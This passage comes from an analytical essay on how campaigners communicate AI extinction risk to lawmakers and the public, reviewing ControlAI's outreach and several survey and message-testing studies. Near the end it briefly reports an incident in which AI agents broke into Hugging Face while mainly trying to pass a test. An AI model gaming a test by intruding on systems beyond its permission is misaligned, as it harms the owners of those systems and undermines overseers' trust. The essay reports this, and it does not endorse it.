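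American offices had similar gaps, most of which were ignorance rather than misconception. García Martínez quotes an advocate who describes working at the Center for AI Policy in the series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House of Representatives didn't know that people can't simply read a language model to see how it works. A district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

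These accounts come from people who want lawmakers to act, and no independent party checked what was said in the meetings. They are still useful because people tend to reveal false assumptions when they ask questions, and a poll with fixed answers can easily miss those assumptions.

García Martínez's advice fits neither format neatly. She recommends starting from what the listener already knows, replacing jargon with plain words, and using real examples of worrying behaviour by AI systems. She opens with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its famous signatories, because a claim from them carries more weight than one from her. She also warns against too much technical detail, since a parliamentarian who supports a campaign has to be able to explain why.

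One of her suggested lines, "AI is grown, not built", contradicts the belief that AI follows a script. But it could also suggest that AI simply grows by itself, which would lead listeners to underestimate how much developers control. Developers choose the training material, decide which behaviour to reward and can test the result. The line needs a sentence explaining this, but a politician repeating it on television may leave the explanation out.

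### What a signature shows

ControlAI measures its success by how many parliamentarians sign its campaign statement, which mentions extinction risk and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In the first account, about one in three of those it briefed had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, and that about 48.5% of parliamentarians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. The assessment comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this.

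This is impressive as political organising. About three full-time staff worked on the campaign, and they started with no contacts in Parliament. It has also led to a bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, though bills of this type very rarely become law.

The signatures have the same weakness as the Schiffs' clicks as evidence about beliefs. A parliamentarian could sign because the briefing corrected a misconception, because constituents had written in, or because a respected colleague had signed. García Martínez writes that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, partly because those supporters introduced colleagues and made signing feel less risky. There was also no comparison group, and people who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open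 to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

The statement also combines a checkable fact about what leading AI scientists and chief executives have said, a forecast about national security, and a call for binding rules. A lawmaker could agree with all three and still believe that an engineer programmed every deception by an AI system.

ControlAI could find out what its briefings teach by asking lawmakers a few factual questions beforehand and again a month later. One question might be whether a developer can remove a behaviour from a model by deleting a line of code. ControlAI could also choose at random which lawmakers hear a technical explanation first and which hear the story of a real incident. With about 70 lawmakers in each group, the comparison would detect only a fairly large difference, but it would provide the first direct evidence on which format corrects legislators' beliefs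 about frontier AI.

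## What warnings about catastrophe do to public beliefs

ControlAI also tries to reach the public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it sponsored an episode of the science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". The view count is a rough measure of how many people saw the episode, but it doesn't measure what they thought of the warning.

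A warning about catastrophe can make people more concerned, more willing to act, or more accurate in their beliefs. Campaigners mostly measure the first two. For example, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had people spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Their beliefs may also have become more accurate, but these questions did not measure that.

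### Why more concern is not more accuracy

Suppose a warning adds five percentage points to everyone's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The table uses invented figures to show how far three people's estimates are from a reference estimate before and after the warning, with the reference set first at 5% and then at 10%.

| Estimate before and after | Distance from 5% (points) | Distance from 10% (points) |
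|---|---|---|
| 1%, then 6% | 4, then 1 | 9, then 4 |
| 7%, then 12% | 2, then 7 | 3, then 2 |
| 40%, then 45% | 35, then 40 | 30, then 35 |

All three people are more worried. The person who started at 1% has moved closer to the 5% reference, and the person who started at 40% has moved further from it. Whether the person in the middle row has become more accurate depends on which reference is right.

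Nobody knows which is right, and there is no agreed true value. The two references are the medians from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers in 2023 and 2024, and some experts reject the exercise altogether. Thomas Dietterich, former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. So a study can't show that a warning left people better informed if it measures only how likely they think extinction is.

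In an informal poll for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. The mean starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. The poll measured how far the arguments persuaded people, but not whether their estimates became more accurate.

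The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A reader who commented on the results suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and many respondents had started above that. If so, those respondents moved towards the experts' figure, and the argument may have corrected what they thought experts believed, though a campaigner trying to raise estimates would consider it a failure.

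AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy", and its results were often hard to interpret. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents found it the third most compelling. In an earlier round that paired the arguments with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Respondents' opinions moved easily in either direction, so they were probably not firm beliefs.

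### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Many critics say talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

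Researchers can test at least part of this causal claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about immediate harms, and another only about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

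Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Capability is on a five-point scale, while likelihood and impact are on ten-point scales. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

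| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not reliably reduce any of the ratings of immediate harm. The only result in the critics' favour was a drop of 0.42 points in one of these ratings in May, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (*P* = 0.051). That rating rose slightly in the larger June experiment, which was partly an attempt to reproduce the earlier results.

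In the June experiment, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which is unsurprising since many immediate harms are already happening. They rated the impact of both about equally, so the University of Zurich's headline, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, could mislead readers into thinking that respondents believed extinction would matter less if it happened.

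The experiments gave evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to what ordinary readers worry about. But they measured opinions straight after participants read a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Editors and legislators do have to choose between harms, because front-page space and committee hearings are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

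Evidence about governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and it covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, focused on the risks of frontier models.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment and so crowds out concern about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by arguing for self-regulation, but whether talk of extinction gave them that influence is a separate question.

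### Longer warnings

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a weak form of warning. It surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

Readers took a much gloomier view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about loss of control, which is central to most extinction warnings. The survey used different questions about control before and after, which may have hidden a change. Readers may instead have taken a generally bad impression of AI from the articles without absorbing the argument about control.

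The same people described a chatbot in slightly more human terms after reading the articles. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor they report is 2.7, which is weak by the usual standard. If the effect is real, a warning could raise concern while encouraging the false belief that AI is a kind of person. The wording of the articles probably doesn't explain the effect. In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral articles about AI, and whether those articles described AI in human terms made little difference to their views.

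The audience at the Harvard event mentioned earlier heard a much fuller argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event.

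People chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate moved up by one range, from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
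|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher ones. The newcomers may have been catching up with an argument the others had already considered, or they may have been less able to spot its weaknesses. Only two experts changed their answers, so their row is very weak evidence.

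The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident also rose, from 17% to 28%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs, but people can also become more confident in a wrong answer. The audience's estimates started far above the median AI researcher's and moved further from it, toward Soares's own view.

Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk, and he wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. The report acknowledges that the audience had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to give higher answers after hearing him. The study had no comparison group. It also had no follow-up survey weeks later, so the rise may have faded, as the effects of other messages have.

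### Which messages people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages would make them take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing from four messages the one most likely to make them act and the one least likely to.

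Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their results were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk came last. They ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so respondents weren't indifferent to catastrophe in general.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

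- People avoid reminders of death, and may dismiss a message that says everyone will die.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly feels unrealistic.
- They remember and respond to things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate how large something will become if it keeps doubling. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after one year, 64 times after two and 512 times after three. A person who saw it grow from 1 to 8 in the first year and expected the same increase each year would predict 15 after two years and 22 after three. Those predictions would be arithmetic mistakes if the doubling continued, but the claim that AI's abilities will keep growing like this is a forecast.

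Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers apply to AI. The anti-nuclear film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample, since it affected public opinion in 1983 by depicting a war that could have ended civilisation. They reply that people could relate such a war to Hiroshima and the Second World War.

Their test also ranked the messages without measuring how strong each one's effect was, so the message that came last might still have moved a lot of people. The respondents were only predicting their own behaviour, and few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition on AI did.

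A British trial by the Social Change Lab reportedly went further by offering people a real petition. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, the trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and scored how strongly each harm moved them to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction again came last, but job losses did much worse than in the American test, so a campaign that works in one country may not work in another.

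The post also reports that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation. But a paper by Trippenbach and Scala, who work for that foundation, describes this concern as steady at around 60%. Unless this discrepancy is explained, the reported fall is not reliable evidence.

### A real incident instead of famous names

Engagious, a company that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how listeners reacted to two versions of a script in favour of safety rules.

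The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the references to the three men with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing the script's warnings about the future as scaremongering.

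This result agrees with AI Impacts' poll, in which the appeal to experts also did badly. It casts some doubt on García Martínez's practice of opening her briefings by naming famous signatories, though British parliamentarians may give them more weight than American conservatives do.

The August script also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The participants were different too. Engagious gives no sample size or scores and does not name a client, and it was looking for a script that would win support for regulation. The result is a promising idea to test in an experiment, but it does not measure an effect.

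Participants in the August groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, perhaps because the script had mentioned Hollywood. The break-in was real, but the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score on a test, so someone who pictured a machine turning on its makers would have misunderstood why it happened. Engagious reports how people felt about the story but not what they thought had caused the break-in.

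### Whether to lead with the message that mobilises

Trippenbach and colleagues share other campaigners' fear of extinction and disagree with them only about what to tell the public. They argue that politicians respond to issues that voters rank highly, and that voters rank AI low. When voters aren't paying attention, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens. Warnings about jobs and children could make AI an election issue, and the resulting laws might include safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would also help prevent a catastrophe, even if few of the people demanding them were thinking of one.

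The Engagious groups give this some support. In July, participants backed six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and a requirement to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies may not need to persuade people about extinction first.

A law inspired by a narrow worry may, however, stay narrow. Parents alarmed by chatbots that befriend children might be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing about a model that can break into computer networks. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this, and say that campaigners would have to deliberately link each everyday harm to broader rules. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more hopeful example, Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over the death of a girl, Molly Russell, and which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. But the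 Act is still about what online services show and do to their users, and doesn't require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Another objection is that choosing a message because it mobilises people can be dishonest, since it may leave them with a false picture of the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They write that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be, and that such stories are useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that depends on this effect benefits from a misconception, and an AI company could undermine it with accurate statistics.

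Campaigners can reply that every message leaves something out, and that talk of extinction gives people false ideas too, as the references to *Terminator* suggest. They can also argue that people have to start paying attention before they can learn anything. A parent who first worries about AI companions, for example, may go on to ask why developers can't make these systems reliably safe, and so come to understand the larger risks. This is plausible, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to test it.

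The reply justifies the choice of subject. A campaigner who thinks extinction is the greatest danger can talk about jobs first without deceiving anyone, as long as their claims about jobs are true and they don't hide their wider aims. But the reply doesn't excuse leaving people with a mistaken idea of how often chatbots contribute to suicides. The campaigner could tell the same story and add how many such cases are known. That might make the message less effective, though nobody has measured by how much.
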